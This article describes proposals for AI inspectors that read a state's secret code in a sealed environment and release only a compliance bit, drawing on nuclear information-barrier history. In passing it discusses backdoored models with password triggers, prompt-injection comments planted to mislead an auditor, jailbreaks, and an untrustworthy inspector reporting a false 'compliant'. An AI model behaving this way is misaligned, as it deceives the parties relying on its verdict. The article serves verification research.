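# AI inspectors for treaty verification that report only whether the code complies

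## What a one-bit inspection is and why it is proposed

A one-bit inspection is a proposed method for checking whether a state complies with an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI model reads the state's secret code inside a sealed computer, answers a question that both sides agreed on beforehand, and releases only a yes or no on whether the code complies. The rival state should learn only that answer. The proposal belongs to the wider field of verifying AI agreements, which borrows heavily from nuclear arms control, where engineers had already built instruments that report only pass or fail.

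One-bit inspection is proposed because an inspector who sees enough of an AI project to confirm that it obeys a rule has usually seen enough to help a competitor. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list code reviews among the things inspectors might do at an AI developer, and warn that states may find on-site inspections too intrusive to accept. In a similar case, the negotiators of the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, the category that needed intrusive verification, according to War on the Rocks.

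A leak is unusually serious with AI because the valuable thing is a file. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the file has the whole product, and a later ruling won't reverse the leak. Ideas are even easier to leak, since an inspector who could never memorize two terabytes could remember a trick that halves the cost of building a model, which may fit in a sentence. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and international agreements since 2010, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the country in the lead may also refuse to hand over its trained models because they supply much of its negotiating leverage.

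The inspecting party also has secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for whether a model understands biological weapons, which may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A state that sees the test in advance can also prepare its systems to pass while defeating the purpose of the rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both parties' most important secrets secure.

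### The parties and what they handle

The verifying state wants evidence of compliance from the inspected state, which allows its code, models or datacenters to be examined. Technical papers call these states the verifier and the prover. The AI inspector, which some papers call the auditor, is the model that reads the secret material and answers the agreed question. It works in a sealed environment, an isolated computer or room of computers from which only the agreed output may leave. That output is the compliance bit, a single value that means either "compliant" or "not compliant".

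The secret material includes source code, training runs and model weights. Source code is the text in which programmers write a computer's instructions. A training run uses this code and a large body of data to produce an AI model. Thousands of chips may spend weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Thieves would want the weights because anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

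A hash lets two parties refer to a secret file without showing it. A standard formula computes this short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long, from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to reconstruct a large unknown file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. If the inspected state hands over the hash of its code in January and presents altered code in June, the hashes will not match. Using a hash to fix data now and reveal it later or never is called a commitment. A hash alone does not hide data that can be guessed, because anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and compare, so a careful commitment mixes in a secret random number. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a monitoring system that relies on hashes. The verifying party's device may send out hashes of a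 datacenter's traffic, but the datacenter's operator recomputes each hash before it leaves the building to check that the device has not hidden secrets in the message.

### A rule that counting chips cannot check

A hypothetical rule, for example, might forbid any AI system to launch a further training run without human approval. Two states might want this rule if they feared that AI systems would begin to build their own successors with nobody in charge. The closest match in the verification literature is probably an unlicensed training run, which Wasil and colleagues include in their list of violations.

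Much of the work on AI verification concerns hardware. Inspectors can count chips and use their electricity consumption to estimate roughly how much computing they do. Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used in training. An agreement might forbid any training run above some total. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine such a limit in detail in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but they treat the size of a run only as a proxy for the danger of the resulting model.

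The proxy fails altogether for the human-approval rule. Suppose a datacenter runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is roughly 10^25 operations, the scale that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful models of 2024. An inspector with perfect meters would measure the same total whether a committee had approved the run or an AI agent had started it without approval. Lowering the limit does not help, because the rule also covers brief runs that modify an existing model on a few dozen chips, and these are hard to distinguish from a datacenter's ordinary work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes the more general point that totals such as the operations spent on a model, or the share of computing that goes to training, carry little information about compliance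 with finer rules.

Reading the code might do better. Somewhere in a developer's software sits a scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. In a compliant system every route to a training job passes through a check, in which the scheduler demands an approval signed with a digital key that only certain people hold, and refuses the job without one. An inspector would look for ways around that check:

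- a test mode that skips it
- a setting that approves small jobs automatically
- a file, readable by an AI agent, that contains one of the human keys

All of these would show in the program and its configuration, but not on a power meter. However, the code that launches training runs is mixed in with the code that carries them out, so anyone who searches it thoroughly is likely to learn how the developer trains its models, which is the information the inspected state most wants to hide.

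Code also has limits as evidence, because it shows only what a computer would do if it ran that code, and the datacenter may be running something else. A signed approval proves that someone used the signing key, but not that a person thought about the request.

### Why the inspector would be an AI

A human expert could do this reading but would remember what they read. Harack argues that nobody can guarantee what a human inspector will recall or pass on, but that engineers can write software that keeps and transmits only what its task requires, and that all parties can examine every byte of that software before giving it access to secrets.

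A simple program is enough for narrow questions, such as whether a file matches its hash. Deciding whether any path through a large, unfamiliar body of code avoids human approval takes something closer to judgment, which is why there is interest in using AI. An AI inspector would have some of a human expert's skill, and unlike a human, it can be copied exactly, so each state can keep the same model at home and test it for months before the inspection. Engineers can run it on a machine with no outside connection and discard everything it writes except one bit. A human inspector would remember the code they had seen, but engineers can erase the AI when it finishes and start the next inspection from the original copy, which contains no information from the last one.

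Harack's point about examining software down to the byte applies to conventional programs but not to modern AI models, whose behavior comes from billions of weights that nobody can interpret just by reading them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman described models that behave normally until they receive a special input that works like a password, then act quite differently. He thought it very difficult, with the methods of the time, to be sure that a model from another country contained no such backdoor. He also doubted that exchanging source code would settle the matter, since people have planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects that anyone could inspect.

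So the argument for secrecy has to rest mainly on the sealed environment, and much less on the inspector's trustworthiness. If the surrounding hardware and conventional software let only one bit through, even an untrustworthy inspector cannot send out a copy of the code. It can still give the wrong answer, so the sealed environment would protect the inspected state from a leak but would not protect the verifying state from a false "compliant".

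### Where the idea came from

Shulman (2010) described an early version of the proposal in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He asked how two distrustful states made up of emulations, which are software copies of human brains, could enforce a treaty restricting dangerous technology. Joint teams of emulations, with members loyal to each side, would inspect everyone's territory. Their messages would be public, and short enough to prevent hidden codes. The states would regularly revert the teams to earlier saved versions, so that a country could admit the inspectors without fear that what they learned would help someone attack it, except as punishment for a violation. This scheme has most of the features of the present proposal, including the restricted output and the erasure, but its inspectors could do more than answer yes or no, since each could independently alert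 the world to a breach.

The idea of a one-bit answer appears in *Bits Of Secrets*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson that is not about treaties. Hanson imagined persuading an acquaintance to skip a party without revealing why. Copies of both minds would enter an isolated box, where one copy would explain the secret to the other. The originals would hear only "yes" or "no", and the box and everything in it would be destroyed. Hanson noticed several difficulties that also matter for inspections. The length of the conversation could reveal information, so the box should always run for a standard time. One copy might threaten the other to get the answer it wanted, so an independent judge should sit inside with the power to return "void". Offering to use the box also reveals some information.

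In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart applied the idea to current AI systems and to agreements between governments. They list "zero-knowledge code review" among the mechanisms that AI could make possible. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scher and Thiergart use the term more loosely, to mean that an AI system handles sensitive data and outputs only a final result that is not sensitive. They develop one example further, an "Evaluations Bot" that two countries would design together and send to test each other's models in place of human inspectors, whom a foreign government may find hard to trust. They rated the general approach as of medium feasibility and one to four years away, but warned that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy and that models would need better resistance to jailbreaks,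 which are inputs crafted to make them abandon their instructions. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, states that AI could classify a datacenter's work or evaluate models without leaking sensitive data, given the right capabilities and supporting software.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* applies the same idea more broadly, using secure AI systems as trusted intermediaries between parties that would not otherwise share their information. In its version, two organizations jointly hire an AI auditor and choose the questions. Both receive a report, which also covers how satisfied the auditor was with its access to the data, and the auditor's copy of the data is then deleted. Such a report is more useful than a single bit but reveals more.

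### The position in December 2026

Working prototypes exist, but for other kinds of audit. Harack reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from more than one organization. *Auditor in a box* places a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor, and assumes two parties who distrust each other but do not want to be caught cheating. A state may be far more determined than that, and Harack doubts that current hardware of this type would protect state secrets against the United States or China. Designs for use between rival states exist on paper. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one in which the inspected state hands over signed hashes of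 its computing records but keeps the records. The verifying state can later demand that a random sample of them go into a secure environment, which discloses a result only in a format agreed beforehand. Research interest is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May meeting on obtaining evidence about AI development without unrestricted access to model weights, drew more than 100 researchers. No published account describes an AI inspector at work under a treaty, and the findings Uppsala University (2026) published in June concern how inspections might work under a hypothetical AI treaty.

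## Weapons inspections that already reported only yes or no

Nuclear weapons engineers have worked on a similar problem since about 1990. A country that agrees to dismantle a warhead must convince inspectors that a container holds a real one, but a full measurement of its radiation would reveal a lot about the weapon's design. To solve this, the engineers developed the information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes or fails.

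### From detector to green light

American laboratories demonstrated one of the most complete systems at Los Alamos in August 2000. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, describes how it worked:

1. The host, meaning the country that owns the object, puts it into the machine in a sealed container.
2. Two detectors record gamma rays and a third counts neutrons, since plutonium gives off both. A mechanical iris on each gamma detector evens out the count rate, which would otherwise vary with the object.
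3. A small computer behind each detector turns the raw counts into a quantity such as mass. Each computer handles only its own measurement.
4. Another computer compares these quantities with thresholds and turns each comparison into a yes or no.
5. The answers cross a data barrier to a display outside the shielded enclosures. An earlier prototype used a pair of red and green lights for each answer.

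If anyone breached an enclosure or brought in a secret object the wrong way, a watchdog circuit cut the power to the whole system. This erased the measurements, because the detector systems stored them only in memory that needs power to hold data.

The questions were about attributes, simple properties that a real weapon component should have. The Los Alamos system checked whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239) and whether there was more than 500 grams of it. It also checked the plutonium's age, the absence of plutonium oxide and the object's symmetry. The checks took about an hour, and the machine released six yes-or-no answers rather than one.

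An alternative is to compare the object with a template, a recording of the radiation from a reference warhead. Inspectors might trust the reference warhead because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. Template matching works with simpler detectors and takes minutes instead of hours, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). However, the template is itself secret, and somebody has to store it.

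### What four countries built

Much of this technology came out of the Trilateral Initiative. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, studied how the agency could check plutonium from weapons programs. American engineers showed a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. It tested for the presence, grade and mass of plutonium, but nobody had yet approved it for use on secret objects or checked whether it had been rigged.

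The six-attribute system followed in 2000 under a separate American program. Its builders demonstrated it to a Russian delegation using unclassified plutonium samples and a component of an American nuclear weapon. White calls the demonstration very successful, and the United States certified the system for use at its own facility. The team documented the system as if Russia would check that it was genuine, which suggests that Russia never did.

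VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear center, built the next device with American money and demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009. It checked the same three attributes as the 1999 prototype. Smith and MacArthur (2019) note in *AVNG* that the builders housed the detectors in essentially a room, where the Americans had used shielded boxes, and relied more on software to control the output. The builders tested the complete system with reference materials produced in Russia.

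By then the Initiative had been over for seven years. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a Vienna seminar with two former IAEA officials, records that new administrations in Washington and Moscow declared it a success in 2002 and ended it. Each state was then supposed to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA to put the method into practice, but the negotiations never took place. Thomas Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the Initiative, said one unsolved problem was how one party could check the equipment without making the others trust it less.

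Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. They designed a portable, battery-powered barrier together and built one copy each. The first version was designed to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute for weapon material. In June 2009 they tried it in an exercise that reversed their roles. Norway played "Torland", a state with ten nuclear bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania".

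Torland took one mock bomb apart over several days and presented the radioactive part at agreed points, each time in a different sealed container. The inspectors marked the seals with glitter set at random in glue and photographed the pattern, which would be hard to copy. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that both prototypes worked. However, the host supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, and the inspectors did not check during the exercise that it was genuine.

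The team next measured plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012, using samples of hundreds of grams with varying isotopic ratios, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The engineers later improved the calculation and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples. They concluded that the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but stressed that it was a research tool and would be hard to use in the field.

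An exercise in Britain in December 2010, this time with Norway as the inspecting party, showed part of the reason. For security reasons, the host would not explain how its weapon containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether something in the container or the room could fool the detector. Without that knowledge, even an accurate detector was of limited use to them, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

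None of these devices has been used under a treaty in force. Past arms reduction treaties between Washington and Moscow did not need them, because those treaties required the destruction of missiles and aircraft but not warheads. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* recounts that, to comply with one treaty, the United States cut the wings off B-52 bombers and left the planes in the Arizona desert for Russia to see. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the two countries relied on satellites, declarations and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurements.

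### Why a green light did not convince

Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s were shown a green light as confirmation that weapon components were real. One of them remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). The objection is hard to answer because a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it likes.

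Engineers therefore distinguish certification, in which the host confirms that the device leaks nothing, from authentication, in which the inspector confirms that the result reflects the object and that the device contains no hidden switch. The two checks conflict most sharply after a measurement, when the inspector wants to take the device home and dismantle it, but the host cannot release it because it may still hold traces of the secret.

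The British-Norwegian design partly solved this problem. The host could swap any module at the inspector's request and hand over the removed one for testing. Even after a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is the one a cheating host would most want to tamper with.

Between 2005 and 2008 an American team tried ordinary commercial parts, reasoning that both sides would trust equipment neither had made, especially if they bought it anonymously and chose pieces at random. The software filled about 400 megabytes and included a version of Windows XP. White concludes that using commercial parts made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, because general-purpose products have many functions an inspection doesn't need and their makers rarely publish the designs.

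Kütt and Glaser went the other way. Their barrier runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, against billions in a modern chip. Hobbyists and researchers have mapped the whole circuit, and it is implausible that its designers in the 1970s planted a weakness for use in warhead inspections. The device sorts gamma rays by energy into twelve bins and compares the count in each bin, M, with the template's count, T:

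χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

If the template has 1,000 counts in a bin, a gap of 30 adds 0.9 to the total and a gap of 100 adds 10. Chance alone could easily produce the smaller gap. The object fails if the total exceeds a limit that the parties negotiate beforehand, allowing for differences in manufacturing and age. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and Princeton Engineering says the design costs about $250. But the tests used weak laboratory sources, and some of the supporting electronics are newer than the processor.

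In the same paper, Kütt and Glaser conclude that thirty years of research had not produced a barrier that satisfied both sides. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites this history as a reason to avoid any design that requires both states to trust a complex chip.

A processor as simple as the 6502 can't run an AI model capable of reviewing a large body of code, but it could still control the output, letting only one bit through. The Windows-based American system already divided the work this way, using a single 8-bit microcontroller as the barrier.

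### Never recording the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that would not need trusted electronics, because the secret would never appear in the measurement. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which uses bubble detectors. These contain tiny superheated droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so anyone can read the result by eye.

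Suppose a full detector shows 1,000 bubbles, and a detector at one position behind the reference warhead would collect 300. The host secretly preloads that detector with the other 700 and fills the shortfall at every other position in the same way, which produces a photographic negative of the warhead. The inspectors then put the preloaded detectors behind the warhead under test and switch on a neutron source. If the two warheads match, the first detector gains 300 bubbles and every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform field.

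Neutron counts vary by chance, and a careless host could reveal information about the warhead through that variation. A count that averages 1,000 typically differs from that average by about 32. If the preloaded counts vary in the same random way as a real measurement, the total varies by about 32 at every position, whatever the warhead looks like, so the variation carries no information about it.

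The host could cheat by loading the detectors with the negative of a fake and then presenting the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. If only one set fits the fake, the inspectors catch the host half the time. Lyu and colleagues calculate that in the textbook version of such a protocol, a cheating host's chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 65,536 after sixteen rounds.

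This secrecy holds only when the objects match. When they differ, the field shows where and by how much, so small manufacturing differences between two warheads of the same type are a concern even for an honest host. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which simulates a related method, lists this variation as needing further study. The protocol also depends on a reference warhead, and Lyu and colleagues object that inspectors cannot be sure it is genuine.

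Several groups have tested such ideas in the laboratory. Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory developed an experimental system for comparing physical objects, which they described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). *ZKPs* (2020) likens the comparison to laying a positive image over a negative, so that a match comes out flat gray. According to I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a neutron beam with a filter that physically scrambles the information before any instrument records it.

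Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) report the newest demonstration in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. They view two objects through an anti-symmetric mask, in which each opening has a blocked patch opposite it. Identical objects should produce a steady neutron count, and a count outside set limits raises an alarm. In twenty laboratory trials, matching objects set off alarms about as often as the models predicted. Sweany and colleagues judged that objects that did not match set off alarms often enough to encourage compliance.

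### A neural network instead of a reference warhead

Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy want to do without the reference warhead. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) described their neural network as extremely accurate. The original paper gives no accuracy figure, and all its results come from computer simulation.

In the simulated inspection, neutrons from an external source cause fission in the object's uranium, which releases more neutrons. These pass through a plastic plate with 400 holes. The host has plugged 60 percent of the holes in a random pattern that it keeps secret. An array of 1,024 bubble detectors counts the neutrons that come through. The network, trained on many simulated objects, then outputs 1 if the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium and 0 if it does not. The fakes included an object with its uranium-235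 content cut from 96.3 to 49 percent, and another with 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium removed.

Loose pieces of uranium with the right mass and enrichment also pass as a real warhead. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests the network does not depend on the secret design. But a pass then shows only that enough uranium is present, so a host with uranium to spare could submit loose pieces and keep the warhead.

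The secrecy is also less complete than in the 2014 protocol. The inspectors feed the neutron counts into the network themselves, so only the plate keeps information from them. It scrambles the object's shape, but in the simulations the fakes produced noticeably fewer neutrons than the real warhead. The total count therefore probably still reveals something about mass and enrichment, which states also regard as sensitive.

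The proposed procedure still resembles one for an AI inspector. Before the inspection, the two states would jointly run the simulations, train the network and seal the finished program.

### Chemical samples

Under a treaty in force, chemical weapons inspectors already use software that limits what they learn. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits factories to confirm that they are not making banned chemicals. Its inspectors may analyze samples with an instrument that separates a mixture into its components and records a mass spectrum for each, which helps identify it. An unrestricted analysis could expose a company's trade secrets along with any weapon ingredients.

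According to NIST's *AMDIS*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a program for verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, with support from the US Department of Defense. Mallard, Stein and Toropov explain that the program was designed to work without an analyst's input to protect sensitive information. Inspectors use it on their laptops with a database of more than 5,000 compounds relevant to the convention, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*. Some companies require a "restricted" mode, in which inspectors cannot consult the general libraries that would help them identify everything else in the sample.

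OPCW acknowledges that the restriction may prevent chemists from fully characterizing a sample, and that a banned chemical may be missing from the database. It considers false positives the biggest challenge, because a mistaken finding has far-reaching political consequences. One cause is that some harmless chemicals have spectra similar to those of banned ones. Mallard's *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis* examines this problem for on-site inspections.

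This is still quite different from a one-bit inspection by a rival state, because the inspectors work for an international organization and also tour the plant and read its records. The host can check their tools first. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the equipment arrives in sealed bags and a British technical adviser compares it with an approved list at the airport.

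### What carries over to code

Much of the procedure would work for inspecting code. Two states can agree on the question in advance, choose components at random, test the machine on harmless samples and cut its power if anyone tampers with it.

Template matching is easier for code than for warheads. Two warheads of one design differ slightly, but two copies of a program are either identical or not, so a very simple device can compare their hashes. However, a match does not show that the first copy obeyed the rule. Delegates at a British-Norwegian workshop in 2011 discussed the same problem, calling the difficulty of knowing that an item entering the scheme is what its owner claims the "initialization problem".

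Attribute checks are harder to adapt to code. A detector can estimate the mass of plutonium, and a small chip can compare it with a threshold. No instrument can check the human-approval rule this way, so the machine behind the barrier would have to be far more complicated than the ones nuclear engineers failed to agree on.

Nuclear weapons material is also rare and radioactive, which Baker says makes it unusually easy for inspectors to track. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material, although some, such as the analysis of public information, do not. Because a warhead is a single object, inspectors can seal its container, follow it through the building and monitor its parts afterward, and a host that has given it up for dismantling no longer has it.

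A developer that submits its code for inspection still has the code. The developer can copy it in seconds, change a line later and run the altered version at a site the inspectors have never visited.

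## How an AI inspection runs, from agreed question to signed answer

Because the inspected state keeps its code and can change it, an inspection must record exactly which files the AI inspector read, which question it answered and which software it ran on. Researchers have designed and partly built procedures that do this for commercial and scientific audits. Nobody has tested them between rival states, but most of the steps would also apply to the human-approval rule.

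### An AI model as the trusted go-between

People who distrust each other sometimes confide in a third person whom they both trust. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose giving that role to an AI model. They start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they own. The two could agree on a model, a prompt that asks which number is bigger, a rule that each input is a 32-bit integer, and a rule that the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second". If nothing else can leave the computer, each millionaire learns only the answer. The arrangement has three requirements:

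- The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- The participants control the flow of information. They fix beforehand what may enter and leave, and they can check that the agreed model, prompt and limits are the ones in use.
- The model is capable enough for the task and trustworthy enough for both sides to accept its answers.

Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built into it. The participants X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut its power after each use to empty its memory. They considered all three requirements only partly achievable in January 2025.

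Two months later, in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the proposal fascinating but still mostly science fiction. One of his readers objected that two people comparing incomes don't need AI, because a trivial program would do. That is true of any question that fits into a short program, but the human-approval rule is much harder to write down that way.

One of the examples from Shumailov and colleagues is close to a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data as promised, but the business wants to keep its system secret. They agree on a model and a prompt and build both into the system, where the model has access to the code and the database. The model can answer only YES, meaning that it found a violation, or NO. Both sides receive an alert if it answers YES and nothing if it answers NO. A treaty inspector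 should have to report either result, because silence could mean compliance or a broken machine.

Another example involves attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a statement of exactly which code the machine has loaded. Attestation normally helps outsiders only if they can read that code. Where part of it is secret, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could read the secret part and check it against the outsiders' concerns. They call the result a soft guarantee because it depends on the model's judgment. *Attestable Audit* (2026) adds a way to attach such a finding to a particular file. An auditing program tests a secret set of weights for a property such as resistance to prompt injection (text hidden in a model's input to change its behavior), then certifies the result for weights with the same hash. Anyone who later sees that hash in another machine's attestation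 knows that the result applies there too.

### Signing the inspection plan

An inspection under the human-approval rule would begin with negotiations over the question. A first draft might read: "Can any path through these files start a training run without human approval?" The negotiators would have to settle whether a ten-minute test counts as a training run, whose approval is valid, and whether the inspector may assume the operating system works as documented.

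The states would also have to decide what the model should answer when it is uncertain. The regulator in the example instructs the model to output YES only if the business stores data dangerously, so an uncertain model clears the business. A treaty prompt could instead allow "compliant" only if the inspector has ruled out every unapproved path. An uncertain model would then report a violation. A few words in the prompt could change the outcome of many inspections, so each state has reason to test different wordings at home before it signs.

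The auditor-in-a-box prototype, which Roy Rinberg and colleagues released in 2026, includes a format for such an inspection plan. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the protocol behind it. Both parties sign the plan, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) never evaluates a question outside the plan's scope. Changing the scope requires new signatures from both. The plan is a graph of steps, with arrows showing where each step's output goes. Some steps are ordinary code, whose exact text both parties sign. Others give written instructions to a named open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

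In the demonstration, which has a much milder subject than a treaty, a user uploads some of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerned work. The first step checks that the question is within the agreed scope. The model then sorts the messages, and a filter releases only the totals.

For the human-approval rule, the graph might look like this:

1. Ordinary code checks every file against the hashes that the inspected state submitted.
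2. The model lists every program that could start a training job.
3. The model traces each route to such a job and looks for the step that demands a signed human approval.
4. A fresh copy of the model, which has not seen the earlier reasoning, looks for routes that the first copy missed.
5. Ordinary code turns the findings into "compliant" or "not compliant" and discards the rest.

The last step matters most for secrecy. It is deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, so both states can read it and confirm that it releases one bit no matter what the model writes.

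The two sides choose an open-weight model partly because they have to. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation limits the participants to open models and open-source software, since each side has to see everything the hardware attests to. An open model also makes the inspector easier to fool, because the inspected state can rehearse attacks on an identical copy.

The prototype runs its example plans in a real TEE, but it is far from ready for hostile users. The demonstration lets anyone sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and nobody with a strong motive to break the system has tried.

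### Fixing the files and the terms

The most detailed protocol for the remaining steps is in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), by Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder. It uses three software agents. The prover holds the files and provides them on request. The auditor, an AI model, reads them inside a TEE. The verifier also uses an AI model, which breaks a broad requirement into simple questions and sends them to the auditor one at a time. In a treaty inspection, one state would run the prover, the other would run the verifier, and the auditor would be the AI inspector. Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, so the test did not involve real secrets.

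The prover first hashes every file and lists each hash beside its file name in what Rowstron calls the file map. It then hashes the map to get the corpus hash, which represents the whole collection because a change to any file changes the map. The prover signs the map and the corpus hash and sends both to the auditor.

In a treaty inspection, the inspected state could hand over the corpus hash weeks in advance as a commitment. But the map covers only the files the state chose to submit, and separate evidence is needed to show that they match the code that actually runs.

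The prover also signs a ticket with the terms of the session. The ticket contains:

- a random number for one session only, so that nobody can pass off an old session as a new one
- the date and time
- the maximum number of questions, for example 40
- the maximum number of requests for data that the auditor may make per question, for example 50
- the prover's public key, which others need to check its signatures

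In Rowstron's design, the audited party alone sets these limits. Two states would have to agree on them in the inspection plan, and 50 requests would be far too few. An inspector that opened one file per request would see at most 50 files out of perhaps 40,000, and a single forgotten script could contain the code that bypasses human approval. If only one bit can leave the sealed environment, the inspected state has much less reason to limit what the inspector reads.

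### Proving what the sealed environment runs

When the TEE starts, the processor computes a hash of the software in its memory. The auditor's software creates a new private key for signing its messages and a matching public key for checking the signatures. The hardware then signs a statement containing the software's hash, the new public key and the ticket. Each party compares the software's hash with the hash of the version it examined at home. If the two match and the party trusts the chip maker, it knows that the agreed program is running and that messages signed with the new key come from that program.

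The inspected state can now encrypt its files and send them. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) uses nearly the same sequence to protect private conversations with a model on a rented Nvidia H100 AI chip. The user's computer and the chip exchange temporary keys, the chip proves that it is genuine and in its confidential mode, and every message after that is encrypted and signed.

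Rowstron's own test simulated the TEE and its attestation because his computer lacked the necessary hardware. His auditor also used Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, because the small models that would fit inside a TEE performed worse. Google therefore received whatever code the auditor read. A company might accept that under a confidentiality contract, but it would defeat the purpose for a state, which would need the model to run inside the TEE.

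The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran safety tests inside real TEEs on Amazon's cloud. Running them there cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. States could easily afford this for an occasional inspection, but it is much harder to say whether rival states could trust the chip running the TEE.

### Reading the code

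The auditor has three functions for exploring the files. It can list them, read one, or search the collection. Both sides keep a running record of these exchanges, which Rowstron calls the transcript hash chain. It starts with the corpus hash and the ticket and takes in every exchange that follows:

H₀ = H(corpus hash ‖ ticket)

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

H without a subscript is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end before hashing. Hᵢ is the chain's value after exchange i, and Hᵢ₋₁ is its value just before. The auditor's request for data is qᵢ, which does not include the verifier's questions, and aᵢ is the reply the auditor received.

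Suppose the inspector asks for a list of files, then opens the scheduler, then its settings. H₃ depends on every character in these three exchanges and on their order. If the inspected state later produced a transcript with a different settings file, anyone who recomputed the chain would get a different H₃. Both sides sign the current value with each message, so neither can later deny the exchange.

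The auditor also hashes each file as it arrives and stops with an error if the hash doesn't match the file map. This prevents the inspected state from watching which files the inspector opens and removing violations from the next one before it arrives.

The search function is weaker because the prover runs it and could omit a file from the results. The auditor would notice only if it later opened that file and realized that an earlier search should have found it. In a treaty inspection, it would be safer to copy all the files into the sealed environment at the start and search them there.

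The chain does not stop prompt injection, because the auditor has to read whatever the files contain, including a comment that tells it to ignore errors. Rowstron argues that the prover would have to plant such a comment before computing the file map, so the signed record would preserve the evidence. He considers this acceptable where one party can take legal action against the other. That may deter a company, since a court can order it to open its records. Rival states have no such court, and the verifying state would hold the hashes and signatures but not the transcript that explains them.

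### Filtering, signing and erasing

The auditor may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A short piece of ordinary code checks every reply and blocks anything else, so the verifier never receives an explanation. Four possible answers can carry two bits, so a strict one-bit inspection would have to count "unsure" and "error" as "not compliant", which would produce more false alarms. Rowstron also suggests a fixed response time, such as 20 minutes, if the parties worry that the time taken to answer could reveal something.

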